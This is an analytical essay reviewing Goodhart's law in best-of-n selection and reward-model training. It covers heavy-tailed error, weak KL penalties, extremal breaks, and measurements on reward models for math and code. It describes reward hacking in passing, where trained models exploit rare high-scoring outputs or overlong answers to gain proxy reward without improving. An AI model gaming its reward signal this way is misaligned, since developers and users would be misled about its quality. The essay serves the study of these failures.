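With the t-distributed error, a candidate that scores 100 is barely more likely to be good than one picked at random, while a candidate that scores 2 has a three in four chance of being good. Gui and colleagues calculate that the best number of candidates to draw is 11, which gives the winner about a 0.73 chance of being good. That chance falls slowly as more candidates are drawn, to 0.66 with 100, 0.58 with 1,000 and 0.54 with 10,000. A firm that drew 64 candidates would still do much better than chance.

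The same three outcomes apply to goals with more than two levels. The expected goal approaches the best possible value with normal error, approaches a plateau between the average and the best with Laplace error, and returns to the average with heavy-tailed error. It also returns to the average when only a small share of the errors are heavy-tailed, because almost all extreme scores come from those errors. The size of the share affects only how soon the decline starts. If one candidate in 100,000 gets a heavy-tailed error, these errors change the expected goal of the best-scoring of 64 candidates by at most 0.064% of the goal's range.

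Gui and colleagues tested the predictions in simulations, with a goal spread evenly over a bounded range and a standard deviation of 1. They tried six correlations between score and goal, from 0.5 to 0.95, and picked the best-scoring of up to 512 candidates. With normal error, the winner's quality kept rising as the number of candidates grew, at every correlation. With Laplace error, it never showed a statistically supported decline. With Student's t error of 2.5, 3, 4 or 6 degrees of freedom, it rose and then fell at all six correlations.

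A higher correlation delayed the decline and made it smaller but didn't remove it. At 2.5 degrees of freedom, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 increased the best number of candidates from 12 to 32 and reduced the loss between that peak and 512 candidates from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations. At 6 degrees of freedom and a correlation of 0.95, the peak came at 128 candidates, and the loss after it was only 0.02 standard deviations. At 30 degrees of freedom, no decline appeared, although the theory predicts one eventually.

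These simulations confirm the mathematics under its own assumptions and show that heavy-tailed errors vary widely in practical importance. In some cases the firm should stop at a dozen candidates, and in others it would never notice the problem. The simulations can't show how common heavy-tailed errors are.

### How selective is too selective?

El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a weak Goodhart's law from a strong one by the correlation between score and goal among the options that survive selection. In the weak version the correlation is close to zero and further selection is useless, while in the strong version it is negative and further selection does harm.

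With a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1, exponential error produces the weak kind and power-law error the strong kind. The negative correlation comes from a property of power laws: the larger the error a candidate needs to clear a bar, the further it overshoots on average when it does clear it. Suppose the bar is at 3 and the density of the error falls as the inverse fourth power. A candidate of quality 1 needs an error of at least 2 and, if it gets one, scores 4 on average. A candidate of quality 0 needs an error of at least 3 and, if it gets one, scores 4.5 on average. So among candidates above the bar, the worse ones tend to have higher scores. The lowest correlation El-Mhamdi and Hoang find is about −0.5.

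They also offer a rule of thumb for when to stop: the chooser should keep at least a share of about √(1/ρ² − 1) of the options, where ρ is the correlation between score and goal among all options. For a correlation of 0.9, the minimum share is about 49%. For 0.99 it is 14%, and keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. By this rule, almost no real audit would be good enough to pick one candidate out of 64.

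The rule applies only to a bounded goal with exponential or power-law error, and it is much too strict even there. With exponential error and a correlation of 0.9, the expected goal keeps rising until only the top 14% remain. It then stays at 0.86, so keeping fewer does no harm. With the inverse-fourth-power error and the same correlation, the results are as follows:

| Share kept | Average goal (0 to 1) |
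|---|---|
| Top 49% | 0.74 |
| Top 12% (about the best cut-off) | 0.89 |
| Top 1% | 0.77 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.65 |

A firm that stopped at the top 49% would give up most of the available improvement, and even the top 1% are slightly better on average than the top 49%. The qualitative claim still holds, because stricter selection does eventually do harm, but much later than the published thresholds suggest.

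The rule doesn't hold for other distributions. Independent normal error never produces a harmful cut-off. When the goal follows a power law with a lighter tail than the error's, harm can start very late. In one such example from El-Mhamdi and Hoang, it starts only after about 22 bits of selection (keeping one option in four million), whereas their rule would have set the limit at one in 256. They also report a numerical result for log-normal error in which the expected goal rises, falls and then rises again to a new high, but they warn that the computation may be unreliable. The theorem of Gui and colleagues implies that any such recovery is temporary, because log-normal error also eventually brings the expected goal back to the average.

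### Why a KL penalty doesn't prevent it

Developers who train a model against a reward model usually subtract a penalty proportional to the KL divergence between the trained model and the original one. They hope that keeping the model close to the original will keep it where the reward model is accurate. Heavy tails undermine this hope. Kwa and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that for any heavy-tailed distribution of scores with a finite mean, there is another distribution with an arbitrarily high mean and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the first.

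The construction slightly raises the probability of very rare, very high scores. If scores exceed t with probability 1/t³, one answer in a billion scores above 1,000. Training that raises this share to one in a hundred increases the average score by about 15, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the original distribution. Raising the share of answers that score above a million from one in 10¹⁸ to one in 100,000 gives the same increase with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. By comparison, choosing the best of 64 answers produces a divergence of 3.2 nats, and raising the mean of a normally distributed score by as many standard deviations as this 15-point increase would require about 150 nats.

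If those scores are so high because of independent error, the answers that received them are no better than average, and the model gets a much higher reward without improving. The penalty works when scores are light-tailed, because a small divergence then allows only a small rise in the average score.

The theorem proves that such models exist, but Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that training may not produce them. With an ordinary penalty, they think the reward and the divergence will more likely both keep growing, in which case quality might grow too. If the developer holds the divergence at a fixed level, Kwa and colleagues expect quality to end up near its starting point, because a model can gain more reward by making its rare exploits more extreme than by improving its other answers. They support this with an informal model but don't prove it.

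Capping the reward would prevent the failure, but a cap can cause other problems. One example is a trading agent whose true goal, profit, is heavy-tailed. A capped reward would give the agent no incentive to pursue the largest gains or avoid the largest losses.

Another remedy is to change the penalty. KL divergence averages the logarithm of how much more likely each answer has become, so a ten-million-fold increase in a very rare answer adds little to the penalty. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes Rényi divergence, which averages a power of that ratio instead. In the example above, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 11.5 nats for the answers above 1,000 and 18.4 for those above a million, so moving further into the tail increases the penalty.

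They raised the reward scores to powers such as 8, keeping their signs, to make the tails heavy, and then tested the idea on a small language model. Under the KL penalty, the reward used for training generally kept rising, while the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. Higher-order Rényi penalties gave steadier results. However, the stronger reward model was only a stand-in for human judgement, and the heavy tails were artificial.

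### Does best-of-n escape?

Zhang and colleagues also conclude that best-of-n selection avoids severe catastrophic Goodhart behaviour under some heavy-tailed rewards. Their result covers rewards whose probability of exceeding t is at most of the order of exp(−(t/K)^θ), where K sets the scale and a smaller θ allows a heavier tail. The winner's expected reward then exceeds the average by an amount at most of the order of (ln n)^(1/θ). For θ = 1/2, this is (ln n)², which rises from 21 at n = 100 to 85 at n = 10,000. Theorem 1 allows a trained model to reach an unlimited reward while hardly moving from the original, but this bound rules that out for best-of-n.

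But this bound limits only the proxy score, and a modest score doesn't imply a good candidate. For θ below 1, the bound allows errors with a density proportional to exp(−√|x|), for which ψ shrinks to 0. With a yes-or-no goal and even odds, the winner's chance of being good then returns to 0.5, as it does with Student's t, while the score climbs slowly. The result also leaves out power laws, which have the heaviest tails in this discussion. If exploding rewards are the worry, the result is a reason to prefer best-of-n to training under a KL penalty, but it gives no reason to expect that best-of-n will pick good candidates.

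### The assumption of independence

The most serious objection to the heavy-tail argument is that audit errors are rarely independent of quality. A review posted below *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* calls the assumption of independence implausible. According to the reviewer, the usual worry is that a proxy will stop tracking the goal outside familiar conditions. For example, an expert can judge an ordinary research proposal well but would be misled by an extremely skilful manipulation, and the resulting error wouldn't resemble random noise.

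Thomas and Kwa had already conceded much of this in the essay. They expect ambitious plans to vary more in value and to be harder to evaluate, so large errors and large values would tend to occur together. They add that dependence can sometimes help, since a very good plan might come with a formal proof that is easy to check. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also accept that goal and error are probably not independent when a deployed algorithm changes its own environment, and that their theorems for independent error don't apply there.

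In the later paper, Kwa and colleagues reply that Theorem 1 doesn't need independence, so the KL penalty is weak whether or not error depends on quality. For Theorems 5 and 6, they admit that the independence assumption seems to fail in practice, and they warn that obvious ways of relaxing it make the results false. In one of their counterexamples, the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality, but only mediocre options have any error, so extreme selection yields mediocre options. The reward models they examined looked light-tailed, yet other researchers had seen quality fall under heavy optimisation. They attribute this discrepancy mainly to errors that depend on quality.

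This reply leaves the mathematical result intact but weakens the practical claim considerably. If dependent error can ruin selection even when tails are light, a firm that has made its errors light-tailed may still choose badly.

Whether the error is independent of the goal also depends on the scale of the scores. Raising all scores to the eighth power while keeping their signs, as Zhang and colleagues did, makes their tails much heavier but leaves their order unchanged, so best-of-n picks the same candidates. A heavy-tailed score is therefore not in itself evidence that selection will fail. The theorem applies only if the error is heavy-tailed on a scale where it is independent of the goal, and there may be no such scale.

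For the firm, the argument is most plausible when a score has no upper limit and something unrelated to quality, such as a fault in the scoring software, occasionally distorts it badly. Errors in a pass rate are limited because the rate must fall between 0 and 100%, but they can still be misleading in other ways.

### Why this is still regressional

Thomas and Kwa class the failure in these examples as regressional, and they seem to be right on the definitions of Manheim and Garrabrant, although it looks extremal because the expected goal rises with the score and then falls. The audit works the same way at high scores as at low ones. The score is always the goal plus independent noise, so candidates of any quality face the same distribution of errors. As with normal noise, the winner disappoints because the firm has also selected for error, but with heavy-tailed noise the firm eventually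 selects almost entirely for error.

Under the extremal effect, the relationship between score and goal changes at the highest scores, as it does with the candidates that refuse every request, and the new relationship can't be worked out from the one at lower scores. When the error is independent of quality, someone who knew the distributions of both could calculate in advance where the expected value of the goal starts to fall.

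The two effects also differ in how much damage they can do. When error is independent of quality, a better candidate is always at least as likely as a worse one to score above any given threshold. Selecting by score may then do no better than picking at random, but on average it can't do worse, however heavy the tails of the error are. If a firm's top scorers were reliably worse than its average candidate, independent error could not explain it.

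## The case that the relationship itself changes at extreme scores

On the third view, the main danger is that the top scorers will be worse than a random pick, and models of independent noise leave this danger out. The highest scores may come mostly from unusual conditions, where the proxy may be unrelated to the goal or may even rise as the goal falls.

The review posted below *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* uses smiles as an example. A smile on a human-looking face ordinarily means somebody is happy. In a world with far more lifelike dummies than people, the number of smiles would be no guide to human happiness. The error in using smiles to measure happiness is largest in worlds like this, rather than spread randomly across all worlds, and someone who searches for the most smiles will find these worlds first.

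### Two ways for the relationship to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant divide extremal Goodhart into model insufficiency and change of regime. Their formula for model insufficiency amounts to

U(s) = V(s) + X(s)

where s is the option and X(s) is whatever the simplified proxy gets wrong about it. Here X is a fixed property of the option, so scoring the same option again gives the same error.

Suppose the firm assumes that quality V equals the audit score U, while in fact V = U − 0.02U³. At a score of 1 the missing term is 2% of the score, and at 2 it is 8%, which the firm would probably not notice among ordinary candidates. But quality peaks at a score of about 4.1, falls to 0 at about 7.1, and is negative above that. Manheim and Garrabrant say this often happens in machine learning when someone fits a low-degree polynomial.

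In a simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, an algorithm recommends content to a user for 100 rounds, and the goal is the user's satisfaction. The user's taste drifts towards whatever the algorithm has already shown. The proxy differs from the goal only in one number, which makes it underestimate this drift. The simulation drew 100,000 algorithms that differ in how far they adjust after each response. Proxy and goal had a correlation of 0.8, but the algorithm with the highest proxy value had a goal value of 986, less than 2% of the best algorithm's 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang caution that such a simple model is not compelling evidence about real systems, but it does show that the top scorer can be very bad despite a good correlation, without added random noise.

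If the regime changes at a score of 3, quality might equal the score up to that point and the score minus 4 above it. A candidate that scores 3.1 then has a quality of −0.9, and only candidates that score above 7 are better than one that scores 3. Besides the wind gauge, Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind speed and height, whose relationship changes above the atmospheric boundary layer. The instrument still works properly there, but the air behaves differently.

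Under model insufficiency, one relationship holds at all scores, so a large enough sample of ordinary candidates could in principle reveal the term missing from the model, though a narrow range of scores makes this difficult. After a change of regime, however, the firm cannot learn anything about the new relationship from ordinary candidates, no matter how many it tests.

Both forms are cases of out-of-sample prediction. Garrabrant distinguishes them from ordinary extrapolation error on the grounds that selection itself causes the extrapolation. The chooser leaves the familiar range because the score is high outside it, whereas a random choice would have stayed within it.

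### Limits on what is possible

Garrabrant illustrates the extremal effect with a score and a goal that are correlated normal variables. Options are plotted by score and goal, and those outside a disc around the centre are excluded. Suppose both variables have a standard deviation of 1, their correlation is 0.8, and the disc has a radius of 3. About 97% of the original options lie inside the disc, and the correlation among them is still 0.77.

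The expected goal rises with the score to about 1.45 at a score of 2.1, then falls because the edge of the disc matters more than the correlation. An option with a score of 2.9 can have a goal of at most 0.77, and its expected goal is 0.58. An option with a score of 3 must have a goal of 0. Extreme selection therefore ends with an average option, even though neither variable has heavy tails. Reaching such scores takes a great deal of selection, because only about one option in a million scores above 2.9.

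Height in basketball is a more familiar case. Someone 2.13 metres tall is probably good at basketball, though less good than their height alone would suggest, which is the regressional effect. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record, reached 2.72 metres because of a pituitary disorder. He needed leg braces to walk, had little feeling in his legs and feet, and died at 22. A line fitted to ordinary players would predict that he was outstanding. The prediction fails because his height had an unusual cause, which also damaged his health.

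### Goals with omitted features

A limit like the edge of the disc can arise when the things people value compete for the same resources. If the proxy measures only some of them, the highest scores may come from options that take resources away from the others. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) analysed over-optimisation when a goal is only partly specified and resources are limited. According to Majka and El-Mhamdi, this analysis draws on the theory of incomplete contracts, which studies agreements that can't cover everything the parties care about.

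A small invented example shows how the sacrifice happens. Suppose a model's quality depends on helpfulness and accuracy, developers have ten units of effort to divide between them, and each further unit spent on one of them adds less than the last:

V = ln(effort on helpfulness) + ln(effort on accuracy)

The audit measures only the first term.

| Effort on helpfulness | Effort on accuracy | Audit score | Quality |
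|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1.61 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 2.29 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | 2.30 | −2.30 |

The last step raises the score by 0.01 and lowers quality by 2.3. Quality can fall without limit as accuracy gets less and less effort. The audit may still look excellent among ordinary candidates, because if most developers divide their effort evenly and differ mainly in how much they have, the more helpful models will also be more accurate.

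The danger is greater for an optimiser that can move effort around than for a firm that picks from a list, because the firm can't end up with a candidate that spent 99.9% of its effort on helpfulness unless somebody has already trained one. Relatedly, Majka and El-Mhamdi consider Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's framework better suited to reinforcement learning because it describes the world in terms of states.

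### One faulty score in a thousand

Even with a very rare fault, enlarging the pool can lower the winner's expected quality. Take the audit that is half luck, where quality and error are normal with equal variances, and suppose a bug gives one candidate in 1,000 a score of 10 regardless of quality. Correct scores almost never get near 10, so a faulty candidate wins whenever the pool contains one. If the bug affects candidates at random, faulty candidates have an average quality of 0. The winner's expected quality in a pool of n candidates is therefore its value without the bug multiplied by 0.999ⁿ, the chance that no candidate is faulty.

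| Candidates drawn (n) | No bug | Bug strikes at random | Bug strikes only below-average candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.60 | 1.53 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.84 | 0.34 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 0.00 | −0.80 |

When the bug affects candidates at random, the best pool size is about 130. Drawing 640 candidates instead of 64 lowers the winner's expected quality from 1.55 to 1.16. Without the bug, the larger pool would have raised expected quality by 0.54. In the last column, the same number of candidates are faulty, but all the faulty ones are below average, and the winner from a pool of 10,000 is much worse than a random pick.

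The bug barely changes the correlation between score and quality, which falls from 0.71 to 0.69 when the bug affects candidates at random and to 0.68 when it affects only below-average ones. The firm's own experience wouldn't help much in detecting it either, since a pool of 64 candidates has only a 6% chance of containing a faulty one. This bug would be easy to spot once it appeared, because a score of 10 looks obviously wrong when the next best is below 5. A bug that gave a score of 5 would do almost as much damage in a pool of 1,000, and the faulty candidate would look unusually good.

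### When the worst candidates have the noisiest scores

Selection can also do harm without any bug, threshold or heavy tail, if the size of the error depends on quality.

Suppose half of all candidates are good (V = 1) and half are bad (V = 0), and all errors are normal and average zero. The standard deviation of the error is 0.5 for good candidates and 1 for bad ones, perhaps because bad candidates behave more erratically. The correlation between score and goal is 0.53. Since the two groups are equally large, the odds that a candidate with a given score is good equal the density of that score among good candidates divided by its density among bad ones. The chance that a candidate is good falls from about 80% at a score of 1.33 to 67% at 2, 34% at 2.5 and 6% at 3. To score 3, a bad candidate needs an error of 3, which is three standard deviations for its group, while a good candidate needs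 an error of 2, which is four standard deviations for its group.

| Candidates drawn (n) | Chance that the winner is good |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 73% |
| 10 | 71% |
| 64 | 50% |
| 640 | 14% |

With 64 candidates the audit is no better than a coin toss, and with 640 it is much worse. The individual scores are unbiased, in the sense that their errors average zero for both good and bad candidates.

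Gui and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose quality has a lowest and a highest possible value, and the error in the score of a candidate with quality v is normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ(v). If σ is continuous and largest at a single value v*, and some candidates have quality at or near v*, then the expected quality of the best-of-n winner approaches v* as n grows. If v* is below the average quality, the winner is therefore worse on average than a random pick once n is large enough, and if v* is the lowest possible quality, the winner's expected quality approaches that minimum.

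The reason is visible in the logarithm of the density of a score s for a candidate of quality v:

ln f(s | v) = −s²/(2σ²) + s·v/σ² − v²/(2σ²) − ln σ + constant

At very high scores, the s² term outweighs all the others. It depends on v only through σ and is least negative where σ is largest, so an extreme score is mainly evidence that the candidate's score is noisy. If σ is the same for every candidate, the s² term cancels out in comparisons. The next term, s·v/σ², is then larger for higher-quality candidates, which is why ordinary normal noise is harmless.

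Gui and colleagues simulated this effect with the goal spread evenly between −1.73 and 1.73 and errors about 7.4 times as large for the worst candidates as for the best. The expected quality of the winner peaked at 4 candidates when the correlation between score and goal was 0.5, at 6 when it was 0.6, at 12 when it was 0.7 and at 32 when it was 0.8. Between the peak and 512 candidates, quality fell by 0.60 to 1.94, and the largest drop left the winner worse than a random pick. At correlations of 0.9 and 0.95, quality did not decline within 512 candidates, although the theorem implies that it eventually must. When they reversed the pattern and gave the best candidates the largest errors, quality was highest at 512 candidates for all six correlations.

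The direction of the dependence therefore matters more than whether it exists. Selection will work well if complex candidates are both better and harder to judge, because large errors will then occur mainly among good candidates, but it will work badly if careless or deceptive candidates are the hardest to judge. If errors grow in proportion to the absolute value of the goal, the outcome depends on whether the highest or lowest goal value is further from zero. When both are equally far, the best and worst candidates have equally noisy scores, and the term s·v/σ² favours the best ones.

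### How bad can dependence make it?

Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which selection drives quality to its minimum. Quality follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 and a minimum of 0, and worse candidates tend to have larger errors. Across all candidates, the error exceeds x with probability 1/xᶜ if the smallest possible error is 1, so a larger c means a lighter tail. For a high score threshold m,

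E[V | U > m] ≈ 1/mᶜ

At a threshold of 30, the candidates that pass have an average quality of about 1/900 for c = 2 and 1/27,000 for c = 3. Majka and El-Mhamdi conclude that the lighter tail makes the result worse, the opposite of what happens with independent error.

The result is correct for a fixed threshold, but a lighter tail also lets fewer candidates pass. For high thresholds, the share of candidates that pass and their average quality are both about 1/mᶜ. If a firm keeps one candidate in 27,000, their average quality is about 1/27,000 under either tail. Changing c stretches or squeezes the errors but hardly changes the order of the top scorers. So the case shows that a lighter tail gives no protection when dependence is this strong, but not that light tails are more dangerous at a given selection strength.

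El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the harm can be unlimited. In their example, quality is never above 0 but has no lower limit, and candidates become exponentially rarer as quality falls. The error has a mean of zero and the same variance at every level of quality, so a chooser who checked only these two figures would find nothing wrong. But the upper tail of the error is a power law that gets heavier as quality gets worse. Its density falls as x⁻⁵ at quality 0, as x⁻⁴·⁵ at quality −1, and almost as slowly as x⁻⁴ for very bad candidates. As the score threshold rises, the average quality of the candidates above it falls towards minus infinity.

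Average quality falls extremely slowly as scores rise, roughly in line with the square root of the logarithm of the score, because the candidates with the heaviest tails are also the rarest. Once scores are high, multiplying them by a thousand lowers average quality by about one standard deviation. The theorem establishes that there is no general limit on the harm, but a simple bug is a greater risk for a firm choosing among a few hundred candidates.

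### Are such breaks inevitable?

All of these examples were built to fail, so none shows that a particular proxy will. A distinction in Manheim's *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* (2018) supports this reply. Manheim accepts that the regressional effect is unavoidable but regards extremal failures as mistakes of over-optimisation, which people should be able to deal with if they detect when the regime changes or the metric starts to drift from the goal. He calls this a well-defined problem, though not an easy one, and advises checking against something outside the metric before moving quickly into unfamiliar territory.

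The reply is right that whether the relationship breaks depends on the proxy. The relationship can also change for the better at high scores. For example, an audit might underrate exceptional candidates. So one might expect harmful and helpful breaks to be about equally common, and their effects to cancel out.

Errors that overrate some candidates can do serious damage even if equally common errors underrate others, because selection favors the overrated ones. Suppose the bug gave one candidate in 1,000 a score of −10 instead of 10. The correlation would again be 0.69, but the top scorer among 1,000 candidates would have an expected quality of 2.29, practically the same as with no bug. The firm would lose only a thousandth of its pool, because a falsely low score just takes a candidate out of contention, whereas a falsely high score gets the candidate picked.

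The break is also harder to detect than Manheim's description may suggest, because a firm that hasn't yet selected hard will have seen few or no candidates with very high scores. According to the argument for extremal failure, proxies need not break, but if some options are badly overrated, harder selection makes the chooser more likely to pick one.

### Telling the two effects apart

In principle, the firm can tell the regressional effect from the extremal one by checking whether the relationship it fitted at ordinary scores still predicts quality at high scores. It could use past candidates whose quality it has since learned from real users. In the half-luck audit without a bug, the rule that expected quality is half the score correctly predicts the top 1%'s average quality of 1.88. With the bug that strikes at random, the rule predicts an average of 2.22 for the top 1%, but the actual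 average is 1.72.

If top scorers turn out worse than a straight line fitted to ordinary scorers predicts, that doesn't prove the relationship itself changes at extreme scores. Rare large errors that are independent of quality would also cause this shortfall. Ruling out this explanation requires fitting the distribution of the errors as well as the line.

Gui and colleagues propose a simpler comparison, which subtracts the average quality of all candidates from the average quality of the top scorers, for example the top 1%. If the true difference is negative, independent error can't be the cause. A positive difference is compatible with either effect.

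The group of top scorers must also be as narrow as the selection the firm intends to make. When the bug strikes only below-average candidates, the top 1% are still far better than average, but the bug has affected nearly all of the top 0.1%, whose average quality is about −0.80. A firm choosing from 100 candidates can learn most of what it needs from the top 1%, but one choosing from 1,000 needs to know how good the top 0.1% are.

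## Which failures have been measured in AI reward models

Each of the three views is correct for the errors it assumes, so the dispute is about which errors real scores contain. To find out, researchers need both the score and the true quality of a very large number of outputs, more than people can judge. They have therefore used a stand-in for the human judge, studied the scores alone, or used only problems whose answers a program can check.

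### A large model in place of human judges

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) treated the scores of one reward model as the truth. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters, and OpenAI had trained it on human preferences. They used it to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. Then they optimised answers against a proxy and recorded how the gold score changed. Because a model gave the gold scores instead of people, they could run best-of-n with n as high as 60,000.

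They measured the strength of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the original model's answers. For best-of-n, this divergence is ln(n) − (n − 1)/n, as before. With the gold score set to 0 for the original model's average answer, these formulas fitted the results:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on properties of the proxy, such as its size and the amount of data it was trained on. The gold score rose at first and later fell under both methods, while the proxy score kept rising.

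The best-of-n formula peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to 0 at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. The decline is so slow in terms of samples that, under the formula, a gold score that peaked at n = 64 would return to its starting level only at an n of about 890,000. The reinforcement learning formula returns to 0 at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so Gao and colleagues doubt that it holds for very light training.

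Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had seen results only up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. They found that β shrank smoothly as the proxy got larger. More training data generally helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. When they optimised the answers of a larger language model, the gold score rose less but peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

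### Regressional and extremal parts of the curve

In the normal model, the winner's expected quality is proportional to the expected maximum of n normal draws, which stays between 1.30 and 1.34 times d for every n from 10 to 10,000. So if the optimistic view is right and the error is ordinary noise, the gold score should follow an almost straight line, αd, with β equal to zero. A positive β measures how far the results depart from that line.

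Gao and colleagues interpret the constants similarly. The proxy score rises roughly in proportion to d, and α is the slope at which the gold score would rise if β were zero. They interpret the difference between the two slopes as the regressional effect. They attribute β mostly to the extremal effect, because optimisation moves the answers away from those the proxy was trained on. For instance, longer answers might always be better in the training data, so the proxy scores longer answers higher even when the extra length doesn't help. They had seen optimised models write overlong answers in other experiments.

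The regressional reading relies on a rough approximation, since a straight line did not fit the proxy scores well. The extremal reading is an expectation that was not tested separately. The peak rules out the normal model, but independent heavy-tailed error could also have produced it. Further along the curve, independent error can bring the best-of-n winner back to the average but not below it, while the fitted formula keeps falling without limit. A gold score clearly below its starting level would therefore support the third view, whereas a peak alone fits both pessimistic views.

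The larger problem is that the gold model stands in for human judges, so an answer that both the gold model and the proxy wrongly score highly counts as an improvement. Such answers may be common, since the two models share an architecture and the proxy was trained on the gold model's scores. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that human labellers sometimes pick an answer that only appears to be what they want, but their design doesn't capture this. It also leaves out disagreement between labellers, because the gold model always gives the same answer the same score. The experiment shows convincingly that a learned score can diverge from the score it imitates, but it doesn't measure the gap between a reward model and what people want, which could well be larger.

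### The tails of reward scores

The heavy-tail argument is about the distribution of errors, which nobody can observe without knowing true quality. Kwa and colleagues looked instead at the distribution of scores. They reasoned that light-tailed scores usually mean light-tailed errors, because heavy-tailed errors could produce light-tailed scores only if heavy tails in quality cancelled them out.

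In 2024, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one built on the language model Pythia 1.4B and a larger one called Starling 7B-alpha. One test used 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and the other used 16,000 shorter sequences generated by the chat model Llama 7B. The Pythia-based model's scores for random text looked approximately normal, as did Starling's scores for the generated text. Starling's scores for random text were harder to classify, because one outlier suggested a heavy tail while a standard estimator of tail thickness was consistent with a light one. Kwa and colleagues give more weight to the generated text because nobody would start from a model that writes random tokens.

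Sampling gives little information about events rarer than one in 16,000, so they also ran a search algorithm that edits a sequence to raise its Starling score. The best sequence it found scored only about 2.2, and Llama would almost never have written it. A model that produced this sequence 1% of the time would diverge from the original by more than 13 nats, over four times as much as best-of-64, and its average score would rise by less than 0.03. Catastrophic Goodhart requires the opposite, a large gain in score for a tiny divergence.

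These results are evidence against heavy tails in the two reward models, at least for the kind of text a chat model writes. They are weaker evidence for the optimistic view, because errors that depend on quality can do harm even when tails are light.

### Best-of-n on problems with checkable answers

A program can check the final answer to a mathematics problem against the correct one, so researchers don't need a stand-in for true quality. In an October 2026 preprint, Gui and colleagues used this method on 500 competition problems (MATH-500) and 1,319 grade-school problems (GSM8K). The language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 256 answers to each problem. Four open reward models, three from the Skywork series and Tulu-3 8B, scored every answer twice, once with the question and once without it. Across the two problem sets, this gave 16 conditions.

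In the eight conditions with the question, accuracy did not fall by a statistically supported amount up to n = 256. It peaked at n = 256 in only one of them, a Skywork model on MATH-500. On GSM8K, all four reward models reached their highest accuracy between n = 12 and n = 24 and ended within 0.7 percentage points of it, so drawing 256 answers instead of 24 would have taken about ten times as many samples for no benefit. The flat curves look like the plateau that exponential errors produce, but they could also occur because Qwen almost never solves the remaining problems.

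The one clear decline came from Tulu on MATH-500 without the question, where the best n fell from 64 to 4. To find out why, Gui and colleagues ran two more versions, one with a placeholder instead of the question and one with a question that belonged to a different answer.

| Input to Tulu | Rank accuracy | Accuracy of the top 1%, compared with all answers | Best n | Loss between the best n and 256 |
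|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 0.74 | +5.4 points | 64 | 0.5 points, within chance |
| Answer alone | 0.58 | −3.1 points | 4 | 6.0 points |
| Placeholder and answer | 0.70 | +4.9 points | 96 | 0.8 points, within chance |
| Wrong question and answer | 0.61 | +2.3 points | 16 | 1.0 point, within chance |

In the second row, answers in the top 1% were correct less often than answers in general. Independent error can't cause this, so the third view is right that the errors in this case were related to what the answers were like.

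This result is a less convincing example of the extremal effect. The placeholder version also hides the question, yet it did almost as well as the full input, so missing information can't be the whole cause. The answer-alone format also put the answer in the user's message, where the question normally goes, and Gui and colleagues call this change of role an important confound. Finally, an extremal failure would leave ordinary scores intact, but this one started well below the extremes. Selection worked best at an n of 3 or 4, which places the turn in the calibration curve near the 75th percentile.

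The marking scheme may also have contributed. The checking program looks for a final answer in a marked box, and Tulu's top 1% of answers had one 2.6 percentage points less often than the other answers. Some of the answers without a box may have been correct mathematics in the wrong format. None of the other seven conditions without the question showed a supported decline, so this looks like a case of one reward model being used in a way its developers hadn't intended.

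### Failures in code

For a broader test, Gui and colleagues used PPE, a public collection with 32 answers to each prompt. Four language models from 2024 (Llama 3 8B, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o mini) wrote the answers. The collection covers five tasks: mathematics, graduate-level science, general knowledge, instructions with checkable requirements, and short programming problems called MBPP+. They tested 13 reward models on each task, for a total of 65 combinations.

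For each combination, they compared the four highest-scoring answers out of 32 with all 32. The top four were worse than average in six combinations, all on MBPP+, and in none of the 52 combinations outside programming. In the table, random scores would give a rank accuracy of 0.5.

| Reward model on MBPP+ | Rank accuracy | Best n | Loss of accuracy between the best n and 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus 7B | 0.54 | 2 | 5.9 points |
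| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.51 | 2 | 4.3 points |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 0.46 | 1 | 4.5 points |
| Nemotron 340B | 0.48 | 1 | 7.6 points |
| Starling 7B | 0.39 | 1 | 16.5 points |
| InternLM2 7B | 0.45 | 1 | 17.1 points |

The table shows fewer Goodhart effects than it seems to. Four of these reward models have a rank accuracy below 0.5, so they rank wrong programs above right ones more often than not. With these models, even picking the higher-scoring of two programs does worse than picking at random. This is neither a regressional nor an extremal effect, because both start from a proxy that works for ordinary options. Accuracy rose and then fell with two models, but the pattern was statistically supported only for Eurus. Eurus is therefore the only clear case among 65 combinations where selection helped and then harmed, and it stopped helping at n = 2.

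Kwa and colleagues found that the scores Starling 7B gave to generated text were approximately normal. The texts were different, so the two findings don't conflict, but a developer who took the light tail of those scores as a sign of safety would have lost 16.5 points of accuracy on code. Nemotron failed too, although it is by far the largest of the 13 reward models. Gao and colleagues found steady improvement with size, but their proxies all learned from the same gold model, so the result may not carry over to reward models from different developers.

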